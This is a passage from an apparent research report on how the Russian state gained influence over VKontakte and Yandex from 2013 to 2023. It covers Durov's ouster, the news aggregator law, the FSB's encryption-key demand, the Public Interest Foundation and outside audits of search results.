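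The two reasons don't quite contradict each other, because he may have been afraid to mention the FSB in January. His April explanation was also milder than many retellings. He wrote that owning the shares "could prevent me from making correct decisions," and told a St Petersburg news site that "property in Russia is a lever for pressure on its owner." By this account, nobody ordered him to sell, and he gave up the shares so that the state could not threaten to take them. The Moscow Times' *Telegram's Durov Tells Tucker Carlson That Kremlin Pressure Forced Him Out* (2024) summarizes an interview in which he gave a simpler account, saying he had fled Russia over Kremlin pressure to share the protesters' data.

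Durov may also have sold under an earlier agreement. Anonymous sources close to Tavrin and USM told the business daily Vedomosti that the parties had agreed on the deal two years earlier, and that Durov had an option to sell. These sources had an interest in denying any pressure, but Kononov, who was much friendlier to Durov, also writes that an offer from Usmanov to buy the shares was still open when Durov sold. If the option was two years old, it dated from only a few months before Mail.ru lent Durov its votes. The FSB's letter could then have affected when he sold, but it would not explain why Usmanov's side was ready to buy.

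Nobody has published the price of the 12% stake. The Moscow Times estimated that the deal probably valued VKontakte at $3 billion to $4 billion, which would make 12% worth $360 million to $480 million. Kononov's highest estimate is $300 million, about a fifth less than the same 12% would have cost at the price Mail.ru paid UCP nine months later.

### Navalny's group and the dismissal

Durov said that on March 13, 2014, prosecutors demanded that VKontakte close Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption group and threatened to block the whole site if it did not. They had that power under a law in force since February 1, which let the prosecutor general have websites blocked without a court decision if they carried calls for riots, "extremist" activity or unauthorized protests. Mail.Ru Group's *Annual Report 2013* described this law to investors as an event they should know about. The authorities had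 already blocked Navalny's LiveJournal blog that March.

Five days after the prosecutors' demand, Mail.Ru Group's *Acquisition of Bullion Development Limited* (2014) announced that Mail.ru had agreed to buy the company through which Tavrin held his 12%. Three days later, Durov wrote a resignation letter. He announced it on April 1, saying he had had much less freedom as chief executive since the change of shareholders in April 2013. Kulchitskaya's *Vkontakte Founder Resigns as Social Network's CEO* (2014) described the picture he posted with the news, which showed dolphins and the words "So long and thanks for all the fish."

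On April 3 Durov withdrew his resignation and called it an April Fools' joke. He later said the resignation had also been a maneuver to relieve the pressure over Navalny's group. The April Fools' explanation is weak, because he had dated the letter March 21 and the board had received it on March 25. In it he told the board that he had handed over his duties to his deputies. He had considered leaving before. According to UCP, he proposed in July 2013 that Perekopsky replace him, then changed his mind. According to Kononov, Durov was open in January 2014 about his plan to resign within a month or two.

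On April 16, Durov published the FSB's letter, and two hours later he described the prosecutors' demand and announced that neither he nor his team would censor political content, as the journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan recalled for CEPA (2024).

On April 21 the company announced that Durov was no longer chief executive. It said that his resignation had taken effect after a month because he had never properly withdrawn it. Durov learned about it from the news. He wrote that the board had publicly accepted his withdrawal and then "suddenly" found fault with the paperwork, and that VKontakte was now under the full control of Sechin and Usmanov. Global Voices (2014), which translated his statement, noted that he named Sechin rather than Sherbovich.

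The timing of the dismissal, five days after Durov's posts, is weak evidence that it was punishment. April 21 was also exactly one month after the date on his resignation letter, so the company would have chosen that day anyway if it meant to rely on the letter. The company's change of mind is more suspicious. It had left Durov in his job for eighteen days after he withdrew his resignation, during which he publicly refused the demands of two state agencies.

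UCP said it had not known about or approved the dismissal, and that Mail.ru had directed it. Boris Dobrodeev and Dmitry Sergeev took over temporarily. Dobrodeev's father ran the state television and radio company, and Sergeev had once been president of Usmanov's Kommersant publishing house. According to The Moscow Times, Sergeev said VKontakte might offer Durov a job as chief network architect. But Durov had already left Russia and said he had no plans to return.

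### The buyout

After Durov left, his opponents fought over who would succeed him. In June UCP voted against making Dobrodeev the permanent chief executive, arguing that he lacked experience and was not independent. It proposed Leviev, who had sold UCP his shares a year earlier, or Alexei Zakharov, who ran an online recruitment company. UCP complained that Mail.ru rejected every independent candidate, according to *Vkontakte Shareholders Fight Over Pavel Durov's Successor* (The Moscow Times, 2014).

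Mail.ru had owned 51.99% of VKontakte since April 4, when Mail.Ru Group's *Closing of Acquisition of Bullion Development Limited* (2014) confirmed that it had bought Tavrin's stake. Mail.ru told investors, without explaining why, that this did not give it control of VKontakte. The deadlock in June suggests that either owner could stop the other from appointing a chief executive, although one owner alone had apparently been able to remove Durov.

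Mail.ru ended the dispute on September 16 by buying UCP's 48.01% for $1.47 billion in cash. The price valued VKontakte at about $3.06 billion, roughly thirty times its 2013 revenue. Its net profit in 2013 was only 53 million rubles (about $1.4 million). A four-year loan from Gazprombank, a bank founded by Gazprom, covered 40% of the price. Mail.ru had bought its first 52% in stages since 2007 for only $600 million, according to its own figures in *Acquisition of 48% of Vkontakte* (2014).

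The table shows how control passed to Mail.ru. It assumes that Durov could vote Mail.ru's shares until he sold his own.

| Date | Mail.ru | Durov | Tavrin | Owner of the other 48% | Who could cast a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | 39.99% | 12% | 0 | Mirilashvili family and Leviev | Durov, with Mail.ru's votes |
| April 2013 | 39.99% | 12% | 0 | UCP | Durov, with Mail.ru's votes |
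| December 2013 | 39.99% | 0 | 12% | UCP | Mail.ru and Tavrin together |
| April 2014 | 51.99% | 0 | 0 | UCP | Mail.ru |
| September 2014 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Mail.ru | Mail.ru |

Durov therefore lost his majority when he sold his shares to Tavrin, not when UCP bought in. Even if Mail.ru had let him keep voting its shares after the sale, he would have controlled only 40% of the votes.

UCP made between $150 million and $510 million in its seventeen months as a shareholder if it paid what Interfax estimated, and more than doubled its money if it paid the rumored $700 million. Durov got the American companies back and kept Telegram. All three sides dropped their lawsuits, so no court tested UCP's embezzlement claims, Durov's charge of extortion or the legality of the 2013 purchase.

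### Who wanted Durov out

Durov's account can be true only if Sechin and Usmanov took VKontakte together, but the shareholders he linked to them spent much of 2014 in court against each other. According to Kononov, Usmanov was so amazed by UCP's purchase that even Durov concluded Usmanov had known nothing about it in advance.

The evidence that Sherbovich bought VKontakte on Sechin's behalf is thin. Sherbovich sat on Rosneft's board, but that does not show whom he was buying for. Global Voices' *From Igor Sechin to Dick Cheney* (2014) recounts what Vedomosti found when it investigated after Durov's dismissal. People inside VKontakte told the newspaper anonymously that Sechin had supported Sherbovich's bid over Malofeev's. Otherwise it found only a tenuous link through the sale of some Yukos assets. If the anonymous sources were right, a would-be owner of VKontakte needed a patron in the Kremlin,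 but that would not mean Sechin controlled the shares.

Kononov goes further, saying that confidential conversations convinced him of Sechin's involvement and that Durov later confirmed it. Durov had hinted that an oligarch told him so. Kononov worked out by elimination that this was probably Roman Abramovich, who had supposedly asked Putin and been told that "Igor was in charge of the situation." The remark reached Kononov's readers through at least three people, and Kononov had to guess the identity of one of them. The owner of an oil company also told Kononov that Sechin habitually had sellers prosecuted so that they could not back out of a deal. That pattern does not fit April 2013 well, because the police were pursuing the one founder who refused to sell.

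Sherbovich denied that anyone was behind him and accused Kononov of making up his sources. UCP said that neither Sechin nor the government controlled or financed it, but did not say who did. Nosik had wondered in 2013 whose money it was, since the fund claimed to manage $3.5 billion and none of its five partners had a fortune close to that size. Investment funds normally manage other people's money, so the gap is not evidence of a secret owner. But without a list of UCP's investors, outsiders could not identify the beneficial owners of 48% of VKontakte.

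UCP seems to have been trying to make money, and its behavior is better evidence of its motives than its denials. It blocked the son of the head of state television, which a fund working to put VKontakte under loyal control had no reason to do. It offered to change its vote if Mail.ru dropped its lawsuit and helped UCP get Telegram, and it sold its stake as soon as it got a good price.

A purely commercial quarrel does not explain everything either. UCP had a motive to remove Durov, but by its own account it was Mail.ru that removed him, and Mail.ru's side had defended him over Telegram. Mail.ru may have stopped needing him once it held 52% of VKontakte, and he had answered one of its bids with an obscene gesture. Usmanov had also gotten rid of people who embarrassed him in front of Putin before. In December 2011 one of his magazines printed a photograph of a ballot paper with an insult to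 Putin written on it. Global Voices' *Here's Why Mail.Ru's Complete Control Over VKontakte Is Bad News* (2014) recalls that the magazine's editor and the head of the publishing company both lost their jobs.

Most likely, the shareholders had a real quarrel and the state took advantage of it. The police case made Durov dependent on Usmanov, and the demands from the FSB and prosecutors made him a liability to any owner who wanted to stay on good terms with the Kremlin. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have planned the whole thing, but it would fit almost any outcome, so the main reason to prefer it is that the other two explanations leave more unexplained.

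VKontakte probably meets this report's definition of capture, because control passed from a founder who refused the security services to a billionaire whose fortune depended on the state's goodwill. The evidence is much weaker than for NTV, where Gusinsky had a contract, signed by a minister, that exchanged his company for his freedom. The nearest equivalent for VKontakte would be Durov's option to sell to Usmanov's side, which would show when and on what terms he agreed to give up his shares.

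## 2014 to 2021: pressure on Yandex by law and a second golden share

On April 24, 2014, three days after VKontakte announced that Durov was no longer its chief executive, Putin called the internet a "special CIA project" and said that Yandex had begun under Western influence. *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021), a study of Yandex's news service, recounts both remarks. The claim about Yandex had some basis, since foreign funds had paid for much of its early growth.

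Putin's officials could not deal with Yandex as they had with VKontakte, because Volozh, unlike Durov, had plenty of votes and no rival shareholder was trying to get rid of him. Over the next five years, officials and lawmakers instead changed the rules Yandex worked under. By the end of 2019, without anyone buying shares, they had restricted what it showed readers and gained a say over who could own it.

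### The news aggregator law

The first target was the list of five headlines above the search box on Yandex's home page. A Yandex manager estimated in 2017 that about 20 million people a day saw it, while 6 million visited Yandex.News itself. During the fighting over Crimea and eastern Ukraine, the algorithm grouped Russian and Ukrainian reports of the same events. Tatyana Isayeva, who ran the service, remembered pages on which one headline called people separatists and the next called them defenders. Yandex decided to rank each country's own outlets higher for readers in that country. The Kremlin wanted more formal control, and in May 2014 Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Yandex.News should register as a mass media outlet, which would have put it under Roskomnadzor, the state regulator of media and communications.

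On June 10, 2016, the Duma, the lower house of parliament, voted 319 to 0 to pass a law on news aggregators, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia State Duma Passes Law Regulating News Aggregators* (2016). The law covered services with more than a million daily users. Richter (2016), in *New Aggregators restricted in picking news*, explains that their owners became liable for the accuracy of content "essential for the public", unless they copied it word for word from an outlet registered in Russia. They also had to store all news for six months and let Roskomnadzor inspect it. A company's first offense carried a fine of 600,000 rubles, or about $9,200.

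One such fine would have cost Yandex a thousandth of one percent of its 2015 revenue, but the company could have faced many. Global Voices' *Russian Search Engine Will Only List Top News Stories from State-Registered Media* (2016) reported that Yandex had thousands of sources and said it could not possibly check them all. Ranking only registered outlets removed the liability, so Yandex dropped unregistered ones from its home page and the main pages of Yandex.News when the law took effect on January 1, 2017. Readers of those pages no longer saw blogs, the BBC's Russian service or Meduza, a Russian-language news site based in Latvia.

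In 2008 Yandex had talked Surkov out of a list of Kremlin-approved sources. The registration rule gave officials a looser version of that list, because a state agency decided which outlets could register. Wijermars (2021), in *Russia's law 'On News Aggregators'*, calls this a mechanism of indirect media control. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) had predicted that the law would change little, since the government already had so much control over Yandex and Mail.ru. Isayeva disagreed and resigned over the law.

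The first big test of the new system came on March 26, 2017, when more than 60,000 people in 82 cities protested against corruption. While police were dragging demonstrators into vans in Moscow, the top stories on Yandex's home page included Russia's Eurovision contestant and a death sentence for the president of Yemen. *How a New Law Is Making It Difficult for Russia's News Aggregators*, a Moscow Times article written that spring, reported that a headline about the protests had appeared just after noon and soon disappeared.

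Yandex admitted that it had "lagged behind the picture of the day" but denied interfering manually. Its algorithm ranked topics partly by how many outlets covered them, and state media had largely ignored the protests. Navalny, who had led the protests, disagreed, writing that plenty of outlets were covering them and that Yandex must have built an "algorithm of lies". Four experts, two of them former Yandex employees, told The Moscow Times that they believed the company's denial but thought it was incomplete. The blogger Anton Nosik explained what was missing: "You don't need manual intervention to block news that the government doesn't want".

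Officials could also get stories into the ranking. An RBK investigation found that before Moscow's 2014 city election, the mayor's office had entered several hundred district newspapers and city websites in Yandex's database. Publishing companies then reworded good news about the mayor for each site so the algorithm would not discard the copies as duplicates. This worked before the aggregator law, but the law made it easier by removing independent outlets that might have outweighed the copies.

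### The demand for encryption keys

A 2016 law named after the lawmaker Irina Yarovaya lets the FSB demand whatever it needs to decode internet users' traffic. *FSB details new rules for telecom sector* (Richter, 2016) describes the procedure the agency adopted that July for making such demands. In early 2019 the FSB asked Yandex for the encryption keys to its email service and its file storage service, Yandex.Disk. Yandex let the ten-day deadline pass, and RBK revealed the demand months later, in June.

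This demand went much further than the 2011 demand for data on Navalny's donors. With the keys, the FSB could have read any user's mail without asking Yandex about each one. The keys could also have exposed passwords for all of Yandex's services, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

Yandex said publicly that it wanted to obey the law without violating its users' privacy, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Yandex Pushes Back Against Pressure to Share Encryption Keys* (2019). The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian internet giant Yandex takes rare stand against state snooping* reported that most experts were surprised the demand had become public. The publicity seems to have helped. Two days after RBK's story, Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov called Yandex very important for the national economy, and the government promised to do its best to protect the company, according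 to The Moscow Times' *Russian Government Vows to Protect Yandex Against FSB Pressure* (2019).

On the same day the head of Roskomnadzor, Alexander Zharov, declared the matter settled. He said Yandex would not provide the keys, but the two sides had evidently "found an acceptable solution for providing necessary information to the FSB" (TASS, 2019). He inferred this because the FSB had not complained to his agency, so he may not have known the terms, and nobody has published them. Most likely, Yandex kept the keys and went on answering requests about particular people. In August the Carnegie Endowment (2019) wrote that Yandex still had not complied with the demand.

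Russia had ordered Telegram blocked in 2018 after it refused a similar demand. Blocking Yandex would have done far more damage at home. Roskomnadzor had already faced this problem in August 2018, when it threatened to block Yandex's video search over links to pirated television shows. A deputy head of the agency admitted that he did not know how this would affect Yandex's other services, according to Meduza's *Russia's federal censor promises to start blocking Yandex* (2018). A law on who could own Yandex had no such side effect, since users would hardly have noticed the law.

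### Gorelkin's bill

The Duma had considered limiting foreign ownership twice before. The first draft of the aggregator law included such a limit, but lawmakers removed it. A later bill would have capped foreigners' holdings in news aggregators at 20%. The Duma shelved it after the Constitutional Court ruled that the restrictions would violate property rights, according to Meduza's *The right stuff* (2019), a chronology of the pressure on Yandex.News.

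In July 2019 Anton Gorelkin, a member of the ruling United Russia party, introduced a third version of the bill. It kept the 20% cap but applied it to "significant information resources", which a government commission would choose on Roskomnadzor's advice. About 85% of Yandex's shares traded on Nasdaq, so foreign holders would probably have had to sell most of what they owned. Yandex said the bill would destroy the "unique ecosystem" of Russia's internet businesses. The communications minister, Konstantin Noskov, also opposed it and called Yandex a national treasure.

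The bill gained support in August because of a story about old cars. A United Russia deputy had written to two ministries recommending a ban on selling some older vehicles. The newspaper Kommersant reported this, hundreds of outlets repeated the story, and it reached the top of Yandex.News. The deputy then explained that she had meant only commercial vehicles, but the headline stayed up. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, saw "an element of foreign interference". Another leading deputy, Andrei Isayev, said that United Russia's lawmakers were now ready to support Gorelkin's bill.

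By then Yandex was ranking only registered outlets, as the 2016 law encouraged, and Kommersant belonged to Usmanov. Another deputy said he had phoned Yelena Bunina, who ran Yandex in Russia, and asked her to change the algorithm. Yandex threatened to close the news service, according to Daucé and Loveluck. Following the law had protected the company from fines, but politicians still blamed it for a headline they disliked.

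Investors took the bill seriously in early October, when the government indicated that it was considering limits. Yandex's shares fell more than 18%, wiping out $1.5 billion of the company's value. On October 21 they regained almost 9% on reports that the cap would be 50% minus one share, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Shares Bounce Back as Russia Softens Foreign Ownership Rules* (2019), but remained 10% below their price before the fall.

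The softer limit would have mattered much less if lawmakers had applied it to votes instead of shares. Russians already held most of Yandex's votes, mainly because Volozh alone had just under half. But his ten-vote shares would have become one-vote shares when he died, and foreigners might then have held a majority of the votes. Cordell (2019), in *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns*, reported that this worried the government. The concern was reasonable for a government that regarded Yandex as critical infrastructure, but changing the inheritance rules would have been enough to address it.

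On November 18 Yandex announced a settlement that covered much more than inheritance. Gorelkin said the same day that he would withdraw his bill. "I said a thousand times that my bill is not about Yandex," he wrote on Facebook, adding that he would keep working on it and was confident it would eventually pass. Yandex's shares rose 11% that day, to above their price before the October fall.

The two sides had been talking for more than a year. According to Stanovaya, Alexei Kudrin, the head of the state audit office, and German Gref, the head of Sberbank, argued for keeping Yandex private, while the security services wanted more control. She says Putin approved the plan himself. Peskov denied that the government had taken part in the decision. But Volozh said that Yandex had discussed the plan with the Kremlin and received "broad support", according to *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance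 Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*.

### The Public Interest Foundation

The settlement created a Public Interest Foundation, a nonprofit body registered in Kaliningrad, to take over the golden share from Sberbank. Morgan Lewis (2019), the law firm that advised Yandex, said the Foundation would use newly introduced Russian legislation. Putin signed the necessary legal changes eight days after the announcement. Yandex's shareholders approved the plan on December 20.

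The Foundation got several powers that Sberbank had never had. The table compares the 2009 terms with those that Yandex (2019) announced.

| | Sberbank, from 2009 | Public Interest Foundation, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a single holding it could block | Above 25% | 10% or more |
| Seats on Yandex's board | None | 2 of 12 |
| Choice of other directors | None | A say over four nominations |
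| Russian users' data, important intellectual property, agreements with foreign states | None | Oversight, with a power to block |
| Head of the main Russian subsidiary | None | Could replace temporarily in exceptional cases |

The Foundation oversaw Yandex through a new committee of the company's board, made up of Volozh and the Foundation's two directors, who could outvote him. The committee had to consider sales of important intellectual property, transfers of Russian users' personal data to foreigners, changes to the company's rules on protecting that data, and agreements with foreign governments or international organizations. If the committee objected, the board could go ahead only with the Foundation's approval.

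Eleven Russian citizens were to run the Public Interest Foundation. Its *Charter* gave three seats to Yandex managers and five to nominees of Russian state universities. A business lobby, a business school and a fund supporting a Moscow school nominated one person each. The charter excluded recent officials and employees of state-controlled companies, but each university could replace its nominee at any time. Meduza's *'So we aren't shaken'* cites a Vedomosti report that the presidential administration would pick the university candidates.

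The voting rules gave the universities most of the power if they acted together. A buyer who wanted 10% or more of Yandex needed the votes of all five universities and one other vote, so any one university could block the purchase. The same majority could nominate a director to Yandex's board. If Russians ever lost their majority of Yandex's votes, the charter would have moved one of the managers' three seats to one of the universities, giving that university two.

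The Foundation's strongest power concerned national security. With all five university votes and two others, it could declare a "Special Situation" and give Yandex at least seven days to correct it. If Yandex did not, the Foundation could replace the general director of the main Russian subsidiary with a temporary one. The three managers on the Foundation's board could not prevent this if the universities and two of the other outside members agreed. The Foundation's charter requires only that a Special Situation relate to Russia's national security, and refers to the subsidiary's charter for the rest of the definition.

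This came close to effective control, but only in an emergency and for a limited time. RBK reported that the Foundation would have to reinstate the director once Yandex had corrected the problem. Volozh still ran the company, and the Foundation had no say over taxis, advertising or the design of the search page. I would not call the settlement a capture, but it gave people close to the state a veto over any large buyer, which became important when Yandex's owners had to sell after 2022.

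To deal with the inheritance problem, Volozh also promised to put his ten-vote shares in a family trust, where they would keep their extra votes for two years after his death, and agreed not to sell 95% of them for two years.

### Whether the worst was over

Many investors thought Yandex had come out well. Kupriyanova (2019) wrote in *Yandex. The worst is over* that the settlement removed the risk of dramatic changes in ownership, and expected the shares to rise another 13% by the end of 2020. Analysts at BCS Global Markets said the settlement answered all the officials' relevant concerns, according to IntelliNews' *Markets react positively to Yandex' change of governance rules*. ITMO, one of the five universities, reported that Volozh called the Foundation a "golden share 2.0" that would keep out both foreign investors and domestic business groups. He told shareholders that "with this behind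 us," the company could get back to innovating.

Others were less confident. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist who writes about the security services, said the Kremlin had found a way to "tame" Yandex. Stanovaya expected another attack, because the security services considered the deal half-baked and had accepted it reluctantly. She reported that even Yandex's negotiators, though euphoric, admitted their victory could be reversed.

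I think Stanovaya had the better argument even given what people knew in 2019. Yandex had given up lasting rights, and the Foundation's charter established it for an indefinite period. In return, Yandex got a lawmaker's promise to withdraw a bill that he openly intended to bring back. Nothing stopped the state from asking for more. In July 2023 the Duma passed a law requiring more than 50% Russian control of news aggregators, according to Interfax's *Duma passes law requiring owners of news aggregators*.

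The settlement removed the immediate threat, as investors believed, and the share price reflected that. But they were wrong to treat the bill as the main danger, because it was only one of several ways to put pressure on Yandex.

### What outsiders found in the results

An output audit is a repeated outside test of what a platform shows or leaves out. It can detect unannounced changes, but it usually cannot establish who ordered them.

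Daucé and Loveluck audited the headlines on Yandex's home page in 2020. Their software copied the news listings every two hours throughout June, collecting 3,011. Yandex's public database contained 7,107 sources, but only 14 appeared in the listings, and only those 14 appeared through December. By their count, state outlets accounted for about 37% of the June listings. They classed most of the others as private but loyal to the government.

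News rankings often favor a few big outlets. Daucé and Loveluck cite an American study that found 14 outlets dominating Google News too, but many smaller ones also appeared there. No smaller outlets appeared on Yandex's home page. The registration law does not fully explain this, because the database included 220 daily newspapers and only a handful ever made the list. Even so, Daucé and Loveluck concluded that they could not demonstrate outright censorship.

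Yandex's search engine had a better reputation than its news service. Russia.Post's *The limits of compromise* cites earlier research suggesting that Yandex had once ranked sites much as Google did, without state influence. But in April 2020, the website TJournal showed that searches for Navalny on Yandex returned only negative material. Yandex said this was an "experiment".

For the parliamentary election of September 2021, Navalny's team ran Smart Voting, a project that told voters in each district which candidate was most likely to beat United Russia's. A little-known company had registered the name as a trademark, and on September 3 a Moscow court ordered Google and Yandex to stop using the name in search results. Four days later, the authorities blocked the project's website.

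*A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars, 2022) compared what the two search engines showed at the time. From September 10 to 20, automated browsers searched for "Smart Voting" in Russian, usually four times a day. Each search began with no cookies or history and used a connection that appeared to be in St Petersburg, so that earlier searches and foreign locations would not affect the results. The researchers collected 731 links from the first pages of results, 119 of them unique, and two Russian speakers classified the pages.

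Both search engines kept showing results for the phrase. Google consistently linked to the Navalny team's pages, including the blocked website. Yandex showed one link to that website on September 13 and otherwise nothing from Navalny's team. About half of the links on both were neutral. Nearly all of Google's other links favored Smart Voting. On Yandex, favorable links never exceeded 30% of the total and were always outnumbered by hostile ones. Between 20% and 40% of Yandex's top links went to blogs, usually anonymous and often pro-Kremlin. Yandex also gave more space than Google did to conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Pentagon was behind the project.

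Part of this difference has a legal cause. Russian search engines had to remove blacklisted websites, so other results replaced the Navalny team's pages on Yandex. On September 11, for example, 22% of Google's links went to Smart Voting's own sites. But the legal requirement does not explain why so many of Yandex's replacements were anonymous blogs and conspiracy theories. Makhortykh and colleagues tested only one phrase in one browser, so their results show how Yandex treated this subject, not politics in general.

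*Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?* (2023), a broader audit, examined the first page of results for trending searches in Russia over 90 days. Russian state media supplied 7.74% of the articles on Google and 3.73% on Yandex, though Yandex's share rose steadily. But Google showed more news of every kind, including 3.45 times as much as Yandex from a control group of outlets. Relative to that control group, state media was more prominent on Yandex, where it appeared about seven times as often, compared with about four times as often on Google.

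The two studies are compatible. Trending searches cover many subjects, so an average over them can easily miss a bias that appears only when the government cares about the subject. An auditor looking for political pressure would do better to test contested subjects repeatedly, starting before any crisis, and compare the results with those of a rival search engine.

Yandex changed what it showed while Volozh still ran it and foreigners still owned most of its stock, so compliance did not require a new owner. In October 2021 Yandex.News began labeling outlets the state had designated "foreign agents". The company said the rules on aggregators required the labels, but a lawyer for the Net Freedoms Project argued that the duty applied only to the outlets, according to Meduza's *Yandex news aggregator starts warning Russian readers which sources are 'foreign agents'* (2021).

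After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Tonya Samsonova saw a state news agency's headline on Yandex's home page saying that Putin had put Russia's deterrent forces on high alert. The headline did not make clear that this meant a nuclear threat. She told Reiter that she was worried because her father got his news from that page. She asked a major shareholder to show information about the war, and he referred her to senior management. A friend at Yandex who could in effect put news on the home page asked her to stop calling, saying that he was in Moscow and such conversations were dangerous for him.

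## 2022 to 2024: the sale of Yandex to Russian owners

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Yandex had a Dutch parent company, mostly foreign shareholders and a founder who lived in Israel, but nearly all of its business was in Russia. Within four months, Nasdaq had halted trading in its shares, and its deputy chief executive and founder had resigned after the EU sanctioned them. Over the next two years, the Russian government had a say in who could buy the company and, through its rules, kept the price at half of an appraiser's valuation of the business.

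### Nasdaq and the European sanctions

On February 28 Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex and other companies with large Russian operations. The shares had already fallen to six-year lows, according to *Russia tightens grip on media landscape as Yandex sells homepage news* (Marrow, 2022). Trading in Moscow resumed about a month later, but Russia kept out investors from "unfriendly" countries, those that had imposed sanctions on it. Many of Yandex's owners therefore could not sell their shares on either exchange.

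On March 15 the European Union sanctioned Tigran Khudaverdyan, Yandex's deputy chief executive, who resigned the same day. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Head Quits After Surprise EU Sanctions* (2022) reported that the EU relied on an accusation by a former head of Yandex's news service, who had called the company a "key element in hiding information" about the war. The former head was Lev Gershenzon, who had sat across from Surkov in 2008. *Companies operating in the EU that are owned or managed by sanctioned* (López-Istúriz White, 2022), a question to the European Commission, noted that the EU also objected to Yandex's search engine warning people looking for news about Ukraine of unreliable information online.

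The Council of the European Union sanctioned Volozh on June 3. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/883* (2022) accused Yandex of promoting state media in its search results and of demoting or removing content critical of the Kremlin. The audit of searches for "Smart Voting" in 2021 gives that charge some support. The Council also held the 2019 settlement against him, because the Public Interest Foundation gave the government a veto over certain decisions. Volozh had made that concession to stop the state from taking more. Yandex's board called the sanctions "wholly unjust" in a statement three days later.

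Volozh resigned as chief executive and left the board. His family trust had 45.3% of the votes but only 8.6% of the economic interest, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Yandex CEO Arkady Volozh resigns after EU sanctions* (2022), and he let the board decide how to use those votes while the sanctions lasted. He called the EU's decision "misguided and ultimately counterproductive." The sanctions weakened the sellers by sidelining the person with the most votes just as the company's future came up for negotiation. By August one of Putin's top aides had joined the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Tech Giant Unloads News Business as Censorship Grows* (2022).

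### The news service goes to VK

Yandex sold its news service first, having threatened to close it in 2019. The war made the service a much bigger liability because a new Russian law banned "false information" about the armed forces, while the EU punished Yandex's managers for what the service left out.

The buyer was VKontakte's owner, VK, formerly called Mail.ru Group. Yandex and VK had been talking since at least March. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Yandex Sells News and Blogging Products to VK* (2022) cited a report by the news site RBC that Yandex was selling because the economy had changed and capital was harder to get. It also cited an earlier report by the newspaper's Russian service that an order from the Kremlin had delayed the deal. On August 23 Yandex agreed to give VK the news service, the blogging platform Zen and the yandex.ru home page in exchange for Delivery Club, a food delivery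 company. VK (2022) announced that the deal closed on September 12.

VK had close ties to the Kremlin. Marrow reported that the state-controlled gas company Gazprom and Yury Kovalchuk, a banker whom Putin has publicly called a personal friend, had gained more control over VK in 2021. VK's chief executive, Vladimir Kiriyenko, was the son of Sergei Kiriyenko, who held Surkov's old post as Putin's first deputy chief of staff. Surkov had asked for access to Yandex's home page in case of war fourteen years before VK came to own it.

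Neither company disclosed values, but analysts at BCS Express thought the exchange broadly neutral, and both companies' shares rose by nearly 3% that day, so the terms do not look like those of a forced sale. But VK got profitable services, and Yandex got Delivery Club, which was probably losing money. A source close to Yandex gave Marrow a reason for accepting these terms: "We are buying our freedom." The source expected the rest of the business to become "practically completely depoliticised." Yandex kept its search engine, which had about 62% of the Russian market, and moved it to a plainer page, ya.ru.

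If that was the bargain, it did not last. The Kremlin no longer had to worry about Yandex's headlines, but it still wanted a say in who owned the company.

### Kudrin's agreement with Putin

Alexei Kudrin, who had argued for keeping Yandex private in 2019, became its main advocate in the Kremlin. He had known Putin since they worked together in Leningrad's city hall in the early 1990s, and later served as his finance minister. In late 2022 the two men met privately and agreed to split the company, according to The Bell's *Kudrin leaves public office to take top role at new look Yandex*. Several news organizations reported the meeting, but nobody officially confirmed it.

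Under the reported agreement, Volozh would give up the Russian business, including search, taxis and food delivery, but keep the Dutch parent and some younger projects, such as self-driving cars and cloud computing. Kudrin would lead the Russian company and receive 5% of it as a reward for arranging matters with Putin. At the price the buyers eventually paid, that stake would have been worth about $260 million. Kudrin therefore had a strong interest in completing a deal, but a weaker one in getting the sellers a good price, because his stake would be in the company they were selling.

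The board had meanwhile set up a committee to look for a solution. Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024), which asked shareholders to approve the sale, lists its four members: John Boynton, the chairman; Charles Ryan; Alexander Voloshin, Volozh's old go-between with the Kremlin; and Alexey Yakovitsky, whom the Public Interest Foundation had nominated to the board. In November 2022 Yandex announced that it was considering changes to its ownership, and its advisers in Russia began looking for a buyer for a controlling stake.

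### The sanctioned bidders

Most of the Russians who could afford Yandex were already under Western sanctions. In May 2023 The Bell and Meduza, citing four unnamed sources, reported that Putin had approved a group of four buyers. The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Off on Sanctioned Tycoons' Shared Yandex Stake* (2023) lists them as Vladimir Potanin, Russia's richest man; the oil billionaire Vagit Alekperov; the steel magnate Alexei Mordashov; and the state bank VTB. They were to divide the shares equally, while a special fund run by Kudrin and Yandex's executives would hold the voting rights. Kudrin and Sergei Kiriyenko had reportedly cleared the plan with Putin.

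The board turned down Potanin, Mordashov and VTB because of the sanctions, and Alekperov withdrew for fear that Western governments would sanction him too. Putin's reported approval was not enough. Yandex's parent was a Dutch company, so it could not safely sell to people whose assets the EU had frozen. This gave the directors a reason to refuse without defying the Kremlin.

Kiriyenko then suggested new buyers to Kudrin, including a member of parliament, Gazprom's pension fund, a state-affiliated investment fund and Ivan Tavrin, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Tech Giant Yandex Seeks New 'Middlemen' Buyers for Kremlin Handover* (2023). Two unnamed sources said the Kremlin would later ask these buyers to resell their shares to Kovalchuk. Tavrin had done something similar at VKontakte, where he bought Durov's stake and passed it on to Mail.ru about four months later. Someone close to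 Tavrin denied that there were any "specific talks" about Yandex.

By then the owners of Yandex also had to consider that the state might take the company. In April 2023 Putin had signed a decree that let government agencies take over companies from "unfriendly" countries, and the state soon controlled the Russian subsidiaries of two European power companies, Uniper and Fortum. In June the brewer Carlsberg announced that it had signed an agreement to sell its Russian business, but on July 16 Putin put that business under temporary state management. Around the same time, a source close to Yandex's management said that colleagues were discussing nationalization "as a very real scenario." On August 4 a new law allowed the state to end foreign parent companies' control over Russian companies it considered economically significant.

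### Volozh's statement

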